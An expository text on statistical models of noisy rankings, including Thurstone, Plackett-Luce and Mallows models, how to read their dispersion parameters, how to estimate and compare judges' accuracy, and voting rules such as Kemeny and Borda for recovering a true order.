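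Researchers therefore choose the scale's origin and unit by convention. Thurstone set the value of one specimen to zero and used the spread of the judge's perceptions of it as the unit. Fang and colleagues give two common ways to set the origin, either making the values sum to zero or setting one item's value to zero. If σ is the unit, the estimated differences between items show how reliably the judge can tell them apart. When several judges rank the same items, the values are the same for all of them, so the ratios between their noise scales are meaningful. This is why models such as the one in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) can give each judge a separate noise level.

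The estimated values need not be proportional to any physical quantity. Thurstone defined the psychological scale as the spacing of the items that makes perceptions follow a bell curve, so he was not claiming the curve as a discovery. He proposed to test whether one spacing would work for all the items. If a judge's errors are about 10 percent of a river's length, for example, they are about the same size for every river on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, rivers of 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres are as far apart as rivers of 2,000 and 4,000.

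Sometimes the rankings don't even determine the differences. If every judge puts the same river first, raising its value always makes the data more probable, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. The rankings put no upper limit on how far ahead of the others the river is. The estimates are finite only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that some judge ranked above an item in the other. Lester Ford proved this for the Bradley-Terry model in 1957, and Azari Soufiani and colleagues extended it to other kinds of noise, including Gaussian.

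### Adding and removing items

In a random-utility model, adding C doesn't change what the judge perceives in A and B, so it cannot change the probability that A ranks ahead of B. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) points out that, under Plackett-Luce, an analyst with a ranking of five items therefore doesn't need to know whether the judge saw only those five or ranked a longer list from which someone later removed the rest.

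Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a stricter condition, which concerns the judge's first choice. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) defines it to mean that the ratio of two items' probabilities of being chosen stays the same whatever other items are available. The Plackett-Luce model satisfies this condition. In the example with values 2, 1 and 0 and σ = 1, the judge chooses A first 2.72 times as often as B, whether or not C is on the list. According to *Preselection Bandits* (2019), Plackett-Luce is the only model that satisfies Luce's choice axiom, which includes this condition.

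With Gaussian noise, the same values and σ = 1, the ratio of A's chance of coming first to B's is 3.17 without C and 3.25 with it, a small violation. The Mallows model can violate the condition by much more. At φ = 0.5, a judge ranking all three items puts A first four times as often as C. If the judge ranks only A and C, they become neighbours and the ratio falls to two.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives isn't always desirable. Fang and colleagues mention the well-known paradox of the red bus and the blue bus, which can be restated with essays. Suppose a teacher is equally likely to put essay A or essay B first, and a third student then hands in a copy of B with a few words changed. Independence requires A and B to remain equally likely to come first, and the copy is as good as B, so each essay comes first a third of the time. But a teacher who overrates B will overrate the copy for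 the same reason, so A should still come first about half the time.

Replacing the Gumbel noise with independent Gaussian noise wouldn't help, since three equally good essays would still each be chosen with probability one third. The mistake is to assume that the teacher's errors on B and its copy are independent. Thurstone's general law, which allows correlated errors, can describe this teacher.

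### Why Gaussian models are harder to fit

Fitting a model by maximum likelihood requires calculating the probability of each ranking repeatedly, with different guesses for the items' values. In the Plackett-Luce model, this probability is a product of n − 1 fractions. With Gaussian noise, it is the probability that n perceived values fall in a particular order, which is an integral over n variables, each bounded by the next. Pairs have the simple formula with Φ, but *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) notes that larger sets have no closed-form formula even for the probability that an item comes first.

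Azari Soufiani and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they knew of no exact solution or efficient algorithm for maximum likelihood in Thurstone's model. Their method replaces the integral with random draws. It starts with a guess at each item's value. For each judge, it then generates perceived values that agree with the judge's ranking, redrawing them one at a time from a bell curve cut off at the perceived values of the items ranked just above and below. Each item's new value is the average of its draws across all the judges, and the process repeats.

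If the spread of the noise is known, the log-likelihood is provably concave in the values for both Gaussian and Gumbel noise, so a search that keeps moving uphill cannot get stuck on a lower peak. On simulated rankings of five or ten items, three rounds with 4,000 draws were usually enough to find the right order. On real election data, 100 rounds took about 13 seconds per voter on a desktop computer, which is slow for a large election but manageable for a panel of judges.

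The Gaussian model may be worth the extra work. Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared it with Plackett-Luce on people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on ballots from an election with 15 candidates. With samples of 50 rankings, the Gaussian model fitted the data better and predicted rankings left out of the sample better. With 10 rankings, they couldn't tell which model was better. However, their Gaussian model had a separate variance for each item, which Plackett-Luce lacks, so the improvement may have come from this flexibility rather than from the shape of the noise.

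### Places and values

The Mallows and Plackett-Luce models have different formulas but partly agree when the items' values are evenly spaced. Let δ be the difference between neighbouring values, and set φ = exp(−δ/σ). In both models, the judge then ranks the item in place j of the true order first with probability proportional to φ^(j−1). For values of 2, 1 and 0 and σ = 1, φ is 0.368, and four of the six rankings, including the correct one, have exactly the same probability in both models.

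The other two are the rankings that start with B. After picking B, a Plackett-Luce judge picks A over C with odds of 7.4 to 1, because A is still two units ahead. In the Mallows model, the odds are only 2.7 to 1, because A and C become neighbours once B is removed. The ranking BCA therefore has a probability of 0.066 in the Mallows model but 0.029 in Plackett-Luce. More generally, a random-utility judge's choice between two items depends on how much they differ, rather than on how many items lie between them, as in the Mallows model.

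In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use both families to study hiring, where the choice of noise can change the result. They concede that ignoring the candidates' values, as the Mallows model does, may be unreasonable in practice, but they can prove their results for that model with any number of candidates. They call random-utility models "notoriously difficult to work with analytically" and limit their general proof for Gaussian noise to three candidates.

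A random-utility model also needs more data. For ten items, it has nine differences in value to estimate, measured in units of σ, while the Mallows model has one φ and an order. With only a few rankings, estimates of these differences will be rough, and the Mallows model may be safer even though it is less realistic. The extra parameters are most useful when some items are nearly tied and others are far apart.

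Chen, Feng and colleagues show that in both Mallows and random-utility models, exchanging two correctly ordered items in the judge's list makes the list less probable, wherever the other items are. For random-utility models, their proof assumes noise whose density has a concave logarithm, such as Gaussian or Gumbel noise. The property can fail for the judge's perceived values when enormous errors are fairly common, as with heavy-tailed Cauchy noise, because one huge error may then be more probable than two fairly large ones.

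Neither family, in its standard form, can represent a judge with circular preferences. In both, a judge who usually ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C at least as often as A above B or B above C. No set of values, with any σ, would reproduce the choices of the person comparing three flats in Elkind and Shah's example.

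## What do the dispersion parameters say about a judge's accuracy?

A value such as φ = 0.65 gives little idea of how good a judge is. If the central ranking is the true order, three formulas turn it into something easier to picture:

- The judge orders two neighbours correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ).
- The judge puts the best item first with probability (1 − φ)/(1 − φ^n).
- The expected number of pairs in the wrong order is nφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i), where the sum runs over i from 1 to n.

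The formula for neighbours follows from comparing pairs, and the formula for the best item follows from filling the ranking from the top. Diaconis and Ram, in *Analysis of systematic scan Metropolis algorithms using Iwahori-Hecke algebra techniques*, derive the third formula by splitting the number of wrong pairs into independent parts. In repeated insertion, each part is the number of wrong pairs that one item creates when it enters the list. Item i creates φ/(1 − φ) − iφ^i/(1 − φ^i) wrong pairs on average, wherever the earlier items have landed. With φ = 0.5, the third item creates 1 − 3/7 = 0.57 of a wrong pair on average. Adding these averages for all n items gives the third formula.

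The formulas give the following results for ten items. The average place of the best item comes from a similar formula in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*.

| φ | Neighbours in the right order | Best item first | Average place of the best item | Wrong pairs out of 45 | Standard deviation of wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 80% | 1.25 | 2.13 | 1.59 |
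| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 1.99 | 7.27 | 3.36 |
| 0.65 | 61% | 35% | 2.72 | 11.15 | 4.35 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 22% | 3.80 | 15.88 | 5.17 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 15% | 4.65 | 19.25 | 5.49 |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5.50 | 22.50 | 5.59 |

Lev, Mattei and colleagues (2021) warn in *Peer Selection with Noisy Assessments* that the number of mistakes doesn't grow in proportion to φ. Raising φ from 0 to 0.5 adds about 7 wrong pairs, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds another 15.

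A judge can also do well on one measure of accuracy and badly on another. At φ = 0.5, the judge orders 84 percent of pairs correctly but ranks the wrong item first half the time, and names the correct top three, in any order, only 33 percent of the time. Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, found the same contrast with random-utility noise. When genes were ranked by how well each gene distinguishes groups of cancer patients, the list of top genes was much more sensitive to noise than the share of correctly ordered pairs. Someone who will use only the top of a ranking should therefore convert φ into the chance of getting the top right.

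### What makes a number an accuracy parameter

Kleinberg and Raghavan needed a definition of accuracy that covers both the Mallows model and random-utility models. They consider a family of ranking distributions indexed by a number θ above 0, and θ serves as an accuracy parameter if three conditions hold:

- The probability of every ranking changes smoothly with θ, without jumps or kinks.
- As θ grows without limit, the probability of the true order approaches 1.
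- A higher θ gives a first choice of higher expected value. If someone removes items after the judge has ranked them, a higher θ must not lower the expected value of the best-placed item that remains.

The third condition comes from an application in which two firms hire from the same pool. The second firm to hire may find its favourite gone and have to move down its list. Suppose candidates A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. A Mallows judge with φ = 0.5 makes a first choice worth 1.43 on average, and lowering φ to 0.25 raises this to 1.71. If the other firm has already hired A, the same change raises the average value of the judge's choice from 0.67 to 0.80. If it has hired B, the average rises from 1.52 to 1.83.

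The timing of the removal matters. If B had withdrawn before the ranking rather than after it, A and C would have been adjacent, and the judge with φ = 0.5 would have made a choice worth only 1.33 instead of 1.52.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that all three conditions hold for the Mallows model and, with θ = 1/σ, for random-utility models whose noise can take any value. The definition excludes some kinds of improvement. For example, a judge who got better only at ordering the bottom half of the list would put fewer pairs in the wrong order but would not make a better first choice, so the third condition would fail.

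The definition also doesn't fix a unit. If θ meets the conditions, so does any other scale that rises smoothly with θ from zero to infinity. For the Mallows model, Kleinberg and Raghavan use θ = 1/φ − 1, which makes a judge with φ = 0.25 three times as accurate as one with φ = 0.5. On the more common scale θ = −ln φ, the same judge is only twice as accurate. These ratios are meaningful only relative to the chosen scale, unlike the share of neighbouring pairs each judge gets right, which is 80 percent for the first judge and 67 percent for the second.

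### Converting between notations

Published work uses several parameters to describe the same judge. The third column of the table gives φ as Kleinberg and Raghavan define it. They make the probability of a ranking proportional to φ^(−d), so their φ is above 1 and a larger φ means a more accurate judge. The last column gives the σ of a judge with Gumbel noise who orders neighbouring items equally well, assuming the items' values are evenly spaced and σ is measured in units of the gap between neighbours.

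| φ | θ = −ln φ | φ above 1 (= 1/φ) | p = 1/(1 + φ) | σ = 1/θ, in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.667 | 1.44 |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 1.54 | 0.606 | 2.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 0.556 | 4.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.526 | 9.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | infinite |

The symbol θ causes the most confusion because papers define it differently. A judge with φ = 0.5 has θ = 0.69 in Tang's *Mallows Ranking Models* (2018) and θ = 1 in Kleinberg and Raghavan. Tang calls θ the dispersion parameter, even though a larger value means less dispersion. In *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025), θ is another name for φ, so the same judge has θ = 0.5 and a larger θ means a worse judge. Diaconis and Ram also use a θ between 0 and 1, but in their formula a ranking's probability rises with its distance from the reference ranking, which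 is therefore the least probable. The safest way to check a paper's definition is to see how the probability changes when one more pair is in the wrong order.

*Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* describes p as a voter's probability of ordering any given pair correctly, but in a finished Mallows ranking this is true only of pairs that are neighbours in the correct ranking.

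Converting σ into φ requires knowing how far apart the items are, and even then the match is exact only for neighbours. With φ = 0.5 and two places between the items, the Mallows judge is right 76 percent of the time and the corresponding Gumbel judge 80 percent. Zuk and colleagues give a more direct reading of σ for Gaussian noise. If the items' values themselves follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the expected share of pairs in the right order is

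1/2 + arctan(s/σ)/π,

with the angle in radians. A judge whose errors are as large as the typical spread of the items (σ = s) gets 75 percent of the pairs right. Halving σ raises the share to 85 percent, and doubling it lowers the share to 65. To match the 84 percent of a Mallows judge with φ = 0.5 and ten items, σ would have to be about 0.56 times s.

### The same φ on a longer list

The number of items doesn't appear in Zuk and colleagues' formula. In the Mallows model, by contrast, the share of wrong pairs falls steadily as the list grows:

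| Items | Pairs | Wrong pairs at φ = 0.5 | Share wrong at φ = 0.5 | Share wrong at φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.90 | 30% | 47% |
| 10 | 45 | 7.27 | 16% | 43% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 47.3 | 4% | 25% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 97.3 | 2% | 15% |

Repeated insertion explains the fall. The hundredth item forms 99 new pairs with the items already in the list, but the average number of those pairs in the wrong order never exceeds φ/(1 − φ), which is 1 when φ = 0.5. The number of wrong pairs therefore grows roughly in proportion to n, while the total number of pairs grows roughly in proportion to n². By contrast, the chance of ordering neighbours correctly doesn't depend on n, and the chance of putting the best item first settles at 1 − φ as n grows.

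A simulation by Lev and colleagues shows how misleading this can be. Each of 200 reviewers nominates three of nine colleagues. The paper reports that at φ = 0.5 only a few reviewers make even one wrong nomination, and that two wrong nominations become at all likely only when φ reaches about 0.95. But a judge who ranked only nine items with φ = 0.5 would get the top three right just a third of the time. The reviewers presumably do better because each one's nine colleagues are scattered through a single ranking of all 200, with most of them many places apart.

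In *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy asked which behaviour real rankings show. They looked at three sources in which the number of items varies widely:

- media outlets' weekly rankings of American college football teams, some covering one division and some two;
- Spotify's daily charts, grouped by country and month, without the songs that dropped out during the month;
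- the order in which cyclists finished the stages of each Tour de France.

Only the football outlets are judges in the ordinary sense. In the other two sources, each day or stage acts as a judge that measures the songs' popularity or the cyclists' strength with some error. Since nobody knows the true orders, the study measured how far each set of rankings was from complete agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1. In all three sources, this distance stayed about the same as the lists grew, whereas a Mallows model with a fixed φ predicts that it shrinks towards zero.

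As a result, φ has to be higher for a longer list from the same source. Spotify charts with 50 to 60 songs gave an estimate of about 0.6 for φ, and charts with 160 songs gave about 0.8. Both estimates imply that about 5 percent of pairs are in the wrong order.

Boehmer and colleagues attribute the difference to where new items belong in the true order. The standard model adds them at the end, but a new song or cyclist can belong anywhere, so the items become more crowded. This also happens in random-utility models if the items come from a fixed population, which is why Zuk and colleagues' formula doesn't include the number of items.

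Boehmer and colleagues therefore recommend the normalised model, whose parameter, norm-φ, is the expected number of wrong pairs divided by the number expected from a guesser. It is 0 for a perfect judge, 1 for a guesser, and always twice the expected share of wrong pairs. To generate rankings, a computer converts norm-φ into an ordinary φ by trial and error, since no simple formula is available. A norm-φ of 0.32 corresponds to a φ of 0.25 for three items, 0.5 for ten and 0.83 for fifty.

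They illustrate the danger with the example of a company that asks people to rank five conventional advertisements and 25 provocative ones. The company estimates φ = 0.5 for the first set and 0.9 for the second, and concludes that opinions about the provocative advertisements vary far more. On the rescaled measure, φ = 0.5 with five items is equivalent to about 0.82 with 25. People still disagree more about the provocative advertisements, with 35 percent of pairs out of order compared with 25 percent for the conventional ones, but the difference is much smaller than the original estimates suggest.

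The same caution applies to φ values reported for long lists. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* fitted the Mallows model to rankings in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and most collections with more than 80 items had an estimated φ of roughly 0.8 to 0.95. Voters with such values would be hard to tell from guessers if they ranked ten items, but with 100 items, φ = 0.9 puts only 15 percent of pairs in the wrong order, a slightly smaller share than φ = 0.5 does with ten.

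This evidence comes from only three sources, and Boehmer and colleagues describe hypothetical cases that the standard model would fit better. If a website extends its list of the best smartphones from ten to twenty, the added phones are likely to be worse than those already listed. The safest options are to compare φ only between judges who ranked lists of the same length, or to report the share of wrong pairs.

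### Judges who do worse than chance

The formula φ^d/Z also works for φ larger than 1, and *Exact formula and asymptotic behavior for the expected number of inversions* (2022) allows any positive value. Above 1, each additional wrong pair makes a ranking more probable, so the most probable ranking is the true order reversed. A judge with φ = 2 is equivalent to one with φ = 0.5 whose rankings are reversed, and gets an average of 37.7 of 45 pairs wrong instead of 7.3. On the scale θ = −ln φ, the two judges are at −0.69 and +0.69.

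Lev and colleagues use a different extension to include reviewers who deliberately mislead. For φ between 1 and 2, they subtract φ from 2 and centre the judge on the reversed order, so 1.5 is the mirror image of 0.5, and 2 describes a judge who always reports the exact reverse. With Kleinberg and Raghavan's notation also in use, φ = 2 can mean a fairly good judge, a judge well below chance, or one who is perfectly wrong.

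A judge who does far worse than chance still has useful knowledge, because anyone who notices the problem can reverse the list. The student who ordered ten US states from east to west got 42 of the 45 pairs wrong. Reversed, the list has only 3 wrong, as expected from a judge with φ of about 0.26. Guessing is a poor explanation for the original list, because only about one random list in 17,000 would have 42 or more wrong pairs. But an analyst who allows no φ above 1 would estimate exactly 1 and conclude that the student was guessing.

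A score slightly below chance means much less. A guesser's score on ten items has a standard deviation of 5.6 pairs, so even 30 wrong pairs would be unremarkable. A judge who is slightly better than a guesser is equally hard to recognise. *Classical patterns in Mallows permutations* (2024) shows that, for long lists and φ close to 1, the expected number of wrong pairs is about (1 − φ)n³/36 below a guesser's, while the variance is about n³/36. The difference reaches two standard deviations when 1 − φ is about 12/n^1.5. A single list of 50 items can therefore be expected to distinguish a judge with φ = 0.97 from a guesser. With ten items, φ would have to be about 0.65.

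### Comparing two judges against a known order

Suppose a judge ranks r different sets of ten items and we know the true order of each. Writing D for the average number of wrong pairs per list, the logarithm of the likelihood is

−r × (θD + ln Z).

Maximum likelihood chooses the θ at which this is largest. Increasing θ slightly lowers ln Z at a rate equal to the expected distance, so the slope is zero when

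expected distance = D.

The estimate is therefore the φ for which the expected number of wrong pairs equals the observed number. No other detail of the lists affects it. Murphy and Martin found the same rule for the Spearman version of the model in 2003, according to *MSmix* (2024), a guide to software for fitting that version.

The undergraduates in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment averaged 7.5 wrong pairs for the presidents and 16.1 for the rivers, which gives φ = 0.51 and φ = 0.81. These figures describe the class as a whole, not individual students. *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022), a model of grant review, likewise assigns one θ to a whole panel, so it cannot identify the better reviewers. Because φ here is based on distances from the true order, it also counts every mistake as noise, including any caused by a false belief the students shared.

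Tang credits Fligner and Verducci with showing that the estimate of θ is easy to compute when the central ranking is known, and Mukherjee with proving that it approaches the true value as the number of lists grows. The estimate is much harder to compute when the central ranking has to be estimated from the same lists. Tang also proves that the estimate is too high on average, which makes judges look more accurate than they are. This happens because a lucky set of lists raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it, and a judge whose lists are all perfect gets an infinite estimate. When the central ranking is known, the bias is usually small. For φ = 0.5 and eight lists of ten items, it is about a tenth of the estimate's standard error, excluding cases where every list is perfect.

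The precision of the estimate depends on how much the number of wrong pairs varies from list to list. Diaconis and Ram give the variance as

nφ/(1 − φ)² − Σ i²φ^i/(1 − φ^i)²,

and note that the distribution is close to a bell curve for long lists. The standard error of θ is 1 divided by the square root of r times this variance. For a judge with φ = 0.5, a single list of ten items gives a 95 percent interval for φ from about 0.28 to 0.90, which includes both excellent judges and near-guessers. Eight lists narrow it to between 0.41 and 0.61.

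On average, this judge gets 7.27 pairs wrong, with a standard deviation of 3.36. A second judge, whose φ is 0.65, gets 11.15 wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 4.35. If each judge ranks only one list, the standard error of the difference is √(3.36² + 4.35²) = 5.50, so the expected difference of 3.88 pairs is only 0.7 standard errors. The worse judge would produce the better list roughly one time in five.

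With eight lists from each judge, the standard error falls to 5.50/√8 = 1.94, and the expected difference is two standard errors. The observed difference would still fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. For an 80 percent chance of reaching that threshold, each judge would need to rank about 16 lists. Longer lists also help. A single list of 50 items from each judge would give an expected difference of about two standard errors, whether we hold φ or the share of wrong pairs fixed as the list grows.

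A likelihood-ratio test compares the judges more formally. One fits the data twice, first with a separate φ for each judge and then with a single φ for both, and calculates

G = 2 × (log-likelihood with two φs − log-likelihood with one φ).

A second parameter can't make the fit worse, so G is never negative. If the judges are equally accurate and have ranked enough lists, G exceeds 3.84 5 percent of the time. Suppose each judge ranks eight lists and their averages are 7.27 and 11.15. The combined average is 9.21, which corresponds to a common φ of 0.58, and G is 4.03, just enough to reject equal accuracy at the 5 percent level. If each judge had ranked one list, the same averages would give a G of 0.50. With few lists, the 3.84 threshold is approximate, and simulating both judges many times with the common φ gives a better one.

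*Clustered Mallows Model* (2024) reports that Marden used likelihood-ratio tests for a related hypothesis, that a ranking is completely random. Those tests, too, depend on the data only through the distance from a reference ranking.

The likelihood-ratio test assumes that the Mallows model describes both judges. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) compares sets of rankings without this assumption. It measures how central each ranking is, which it calls depth, and uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to check whether one set tends to have greater depth than the other. In simulations with six items, where each set came from a mixture of Mallows models, the test readily distinguished a set with φ = 0.2 from one with φ = 0.05. That is a large difference, since a judge with φ = 0.05 gets 95 percent of neighbouring pairs right and one with φ = 0.2 gets 83 percent. If the true order is known, one can apply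 the rank-sum test directly to the number of wrong pairs in each ranking.

Both tests also treat the lists as equally difficult. If some sets of items are harder to rank, both judges will do worse on them, and the extra variation can hide a real difference in accuracy. Having both judges rank the same sets and comparing their scores set by set removes most of this variation.

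## How many independent judges recover the true order, and by which rule?

We can estimate an unknown true order by combining several judges' rankings. Suppose m judges independently rank the same n items, and each follows the Mallows model with the same φ. Suppose also that they have no shared bias, so the central ranking is the true order. We can then work out the best way to combine the rankings and how many judges we need to recover the true order.

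### The Kemeny ranking

Take any order that might be the true one, and let d₁, …, d_m be its Kendall distances from the judges' rankings. Because the judges are independent, the probability of all their rankings together is a product:

φ^d₁/Z × … × φ^d_m/Z = φ^(d₁ + … + d_m) / Z^m.

Z is the same for every candidate order, and φ is below 1, so the order with the smallest total distance, called the Kemeny ranking, makes the rankings most probable. John Kemeny proposed it in 1959 as a compromise between conflicting opinions, and Young identified it as the solution to Condorcet's problem in a 1988 article on Condorcet. We don't need to know φ to find it, as long as φ is the same for every judge. If judges differ in accuracy, the distances from the more accurate judges' rankings should carry more weight.

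Young works through an example from Condorcet's essay, with 60 voters and three options. Of these voters, 23 rank the options ABC, 17 BCA, 2 BAC, 10 CAB and 8 CBA. A wins against B by 33 votes to 27 and B against C by 42 to 18, but C has a 35 to 25 majority over A. These majorities form a cycle, so no order agrees with all three. We can still count how many of the voters' 180 comparisons each order agrees with:

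| Order | Agreements | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| BCA | 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 | 76 |
| ABC | 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 | 80 |
| BAC | 27 + 25 + 42 = 94 | 86 |
| CAB | 35 + 33 + 18 = 86 | 94 |
| CBA | 18 + 35 + 27 = 80 | 100 |
| ACB | 25 + 33 + 18 = 76 | 104 |

The Kemeny ranking is BCA, even though more voters chose ABC. When majority preferences among three items form a cycle, dropping the narrowest majority always gives the Kemeny ranking. Here, the narrowest majority is the one that prefers A to B.

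Each extra agreement makes the votes 1/φ times as probable, so they are (1/φ)⁴ times as probable under BCA as under ABC. This ratio is 16 for φ = 0.5 but only 1.5 for φ = 0.9. Someone who initially considered all six orders equally likely should be 94 percent sure of BCA in the first case and 44 percent sure in the second.

### The best item and the best order

The first item in the most probable order isn't always the one most likely to be best. Condorcet devised another example to attack the Borda count, which his colleague Jean-Charles de Borda had presented to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. In Young's account, 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. The order Peter, Paul, Jack agrees with all three majorities, so it is the Kemeny ranking.

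A candidate's Borda count is the number of times voters rank that candidate above another. Peter gets 41 + 60 = 101 points and Paul gets 40 + 69 = 109, so the Borda count puts Paul first. Condorcet thought this absurd, because votes about Jack should not affect the choice between Peter and Paul.

The Mallows model sometimes supports Borda here. To find the probability that Peter is the best candidate, we have to add up the probabilities of both orders that begin with Peter. With φ = 0.95 and no initial preference among the orders, they are:

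| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| Peter, Paul, Jack | 46.6% |
| Paul, Peter, Jack | 44.3% |
| Paul, Jack, Peter | 6.0% |
| Peter, Jack, Paul | 2.5% |
| Jack first (two orders) | 0.7% |

Paul is the best candidate with probability 50.2 percent and Peter with probability 49.1 percent, even though the most probable order begins with Peter. The votes about Jack matter because Paul beat him by more than Peter did, which makes the order Paul, Jack, Peter more plausible. If φ is below about 0.94, Peter is more likely to be the best.

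Young proved in 1988 that when judges are barely better than guessers, the item most likely to be the best is always the one with the highest Borda count. This is because when φ is close to 1, an order's probability rises almost in a straight line with its number of agreements with the votes, so an item's chance of being best depends on the total agreements of all the orders that put it first. Each of those orders agrees with every vote for that item over another, and these votes add up to the item's Borda count. Each pair of the remaining items appears one way round in half of the orders and the other way in the rest, so votes on these pairs add the same amount whichever item is first.

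With very accurate judges, the item most likely to be best is the one with the strongest worst result in head-to-head comparisons with the other items. For very noisy judges, *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) gives a series of optimal rules for naming the first k items, starting with the Borda count for k = 1 and ending with the Kemeny ranking when k includes every item.

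### Different mistakes call for different rules

The Kemeny ranking is the maximum likelihood answer only when voters make certain kinds of mistakes. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) asked which common voting rules give the maximum likelihood answer for at least one noise model with independent and equally accurate voters.

Every rule that awards points by position is a maximum likelihood estimator of the best item under some model of voters' errors. One such model makes a ranking's probability proportional to 2^s, where s is the number of points the ranking gives to the truly best item. If voters rank independently, the probability of all their rankings together is proportional to 2 raised to that item's total score, so the item with the highest total score is the maximum likelihood choice.

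The noise model also shows what a rule assumes about the judges. Plurality gives one point for first place and nothing for any other. The corresponding judge is twice as likely to produce any given ranking with the best item on top as any given ranking without it on top, and knows nothing else about the items. This is unrealistic for someone ranking rivers by length, because it means they sometimes recognise the longest but cannot tell the second longest from the shortest.

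Other rules fail a simple test. If one answer is the most probable for each of two groups of voters, it must also be the most probable for the two groups together, because their probabilities multiply. The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the item with the fewest first places and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example with two groups of 13 voters:

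| Ranking | Voters in group 1 | Voters in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4 | 0 |
| ACB | 0 | 4 |
| BAC | 6 | 3 |
| CAB | 3 | 6 |

In the first group, C drops out and A beats B by 7 votes to 6. In the second, B drops out and A beats C by 7 to 6. But when the groups vote together, A has only 8 first places against 9 each for B and C, so A drops out first. Therefore, no noise model can make this rule the maximum likelihood method for finding the best item, although a noise model can make it the maximum likelihood method for finding the whole order.

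Four of the rules they study fail on both counts, including Copeland's rule and ranked pairs. Copeland's rule sorts items by the number of pairwise majorities they win minus the number they lose. Ranked pairs accepts majorities from the largest down, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, shows that a rule is a maximum likelihood method for some noise model if and only if it is a scoring rule, in the broad sense that each vote gives points to every possible answer. The Kemeny ranking qualifies because each vote gives an order one point for every pair that the two rank the same way.

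These results require independent voters. Conitzer and Sandholm show that without this requirement any rule would qualify, because one could assume that voters never produce a set of rankings on which the rule gives the wrong answer.

*Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* (Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon, 2004) modifies Condorcet's model by letting the probability p(k) of a correct comparison rise with k, the number of places between the two items in the true order. Judges compare pairs separately. A vote on a pair k places apart then has weight ln(p(k)/(1 − p(k))), so votes on more distant pairs count for more because they are more reliable.

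In one example, nine judges compare four items. A beats each of the others by 5 votes to 4, B beats C by 5 to 4 and D by 7 to 2, and C beats D by 6 to 3. The Kemeny ranking is ABCD, which agrees with 33 of the votes, compared with 32 for BACD. Suppose that judges are right 51 percent of the time about neighbours, 71 percent about items two places apart and 80 percent about items three places apart. The weights are then 0.04, 0.92 and 1.38, and BACD becomes about 2.4 times as probable as ABCD. The 5 to 4 vote for A over B now has almost no weight, while the 7 to 2 vote for B over D is strong evidence that B belongs far above D.

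Finished Mallows rankings are also more reliable about distant pairs, yet the Kemeny ranking correctly gives every pair the same weight. The extra reliability comes entirely from discarding cycles, which doesn't change the relative probabilities of the rankings that remain. In the Spearman version of the Mallows model, the judge's individual comparisons are more accurate for distant items, and the weights are proportional to k. The maximum likelihood method is then the Borda count, which also chooses BACD in the example.

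Truchon and Gordon (2007), in *Statistical Comparison of Aggregation Rules for Votes*, tested how much this choice matters in practice by simulating panels of three and nine judges, modelled on figure skating. The Borda count did well when judges were more accurate at comparing competitors further apart in the true order, and poorly when their accuracy was the same for every pair. The maximum likelihood rule generally did best when it used the judges' true accuracy, and it still did well with values close to the true ones, though a real panel would have to estimate them.

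### How many judges each rule needs

In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) asked how many Mallows rankings each rule needs to return the complete true order with probability 1 − ε, whatever that order is. They proved that no rule needs fewer than the Kemeny rule with ties broken at random. But every rule that returns the majority order whenever the pairwise majorities contain no cycle needs only a number proportional to ln(n/ε), and no rule can improve on that rate. These rules include Copeland's rule and ranked pairs, so a rule can fail Conitzer and Sandholm's test and still achieve the best possible rate.

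So few judges are enough because a Mallows judge orders every pair correctly with probability at least 1/(1 + φ), however long the list is. The chance that at least half of m judges get a pair wrong falls exponentially with m:

P(no correct majority) ≤ exp(−m(1 − φ)² / (2(1 + φ)²)).

A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair lacks a correct majority is at most the sum of the chances for each pair. Each chance falls exponentially as m grows, so m only has to grow with the logarithm of n to keep the sum small.

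The inequality overstates the number of judges. The binomial distribution gives these numbers for at least a 95 percent chance that every majority is right, with rounded values in the last row:

| φ | 10 items | 30 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 73 | 93 |
| 0.9 | 2,300 | 3,100 | 3,900 |

The number of judges needed depends far more on their accuracy than on the length of the list. Ranking ten times as many items takes less than twice as many judges, but it takes about 40 times as many judges with φ = 0.9 as with φ = 0.5.

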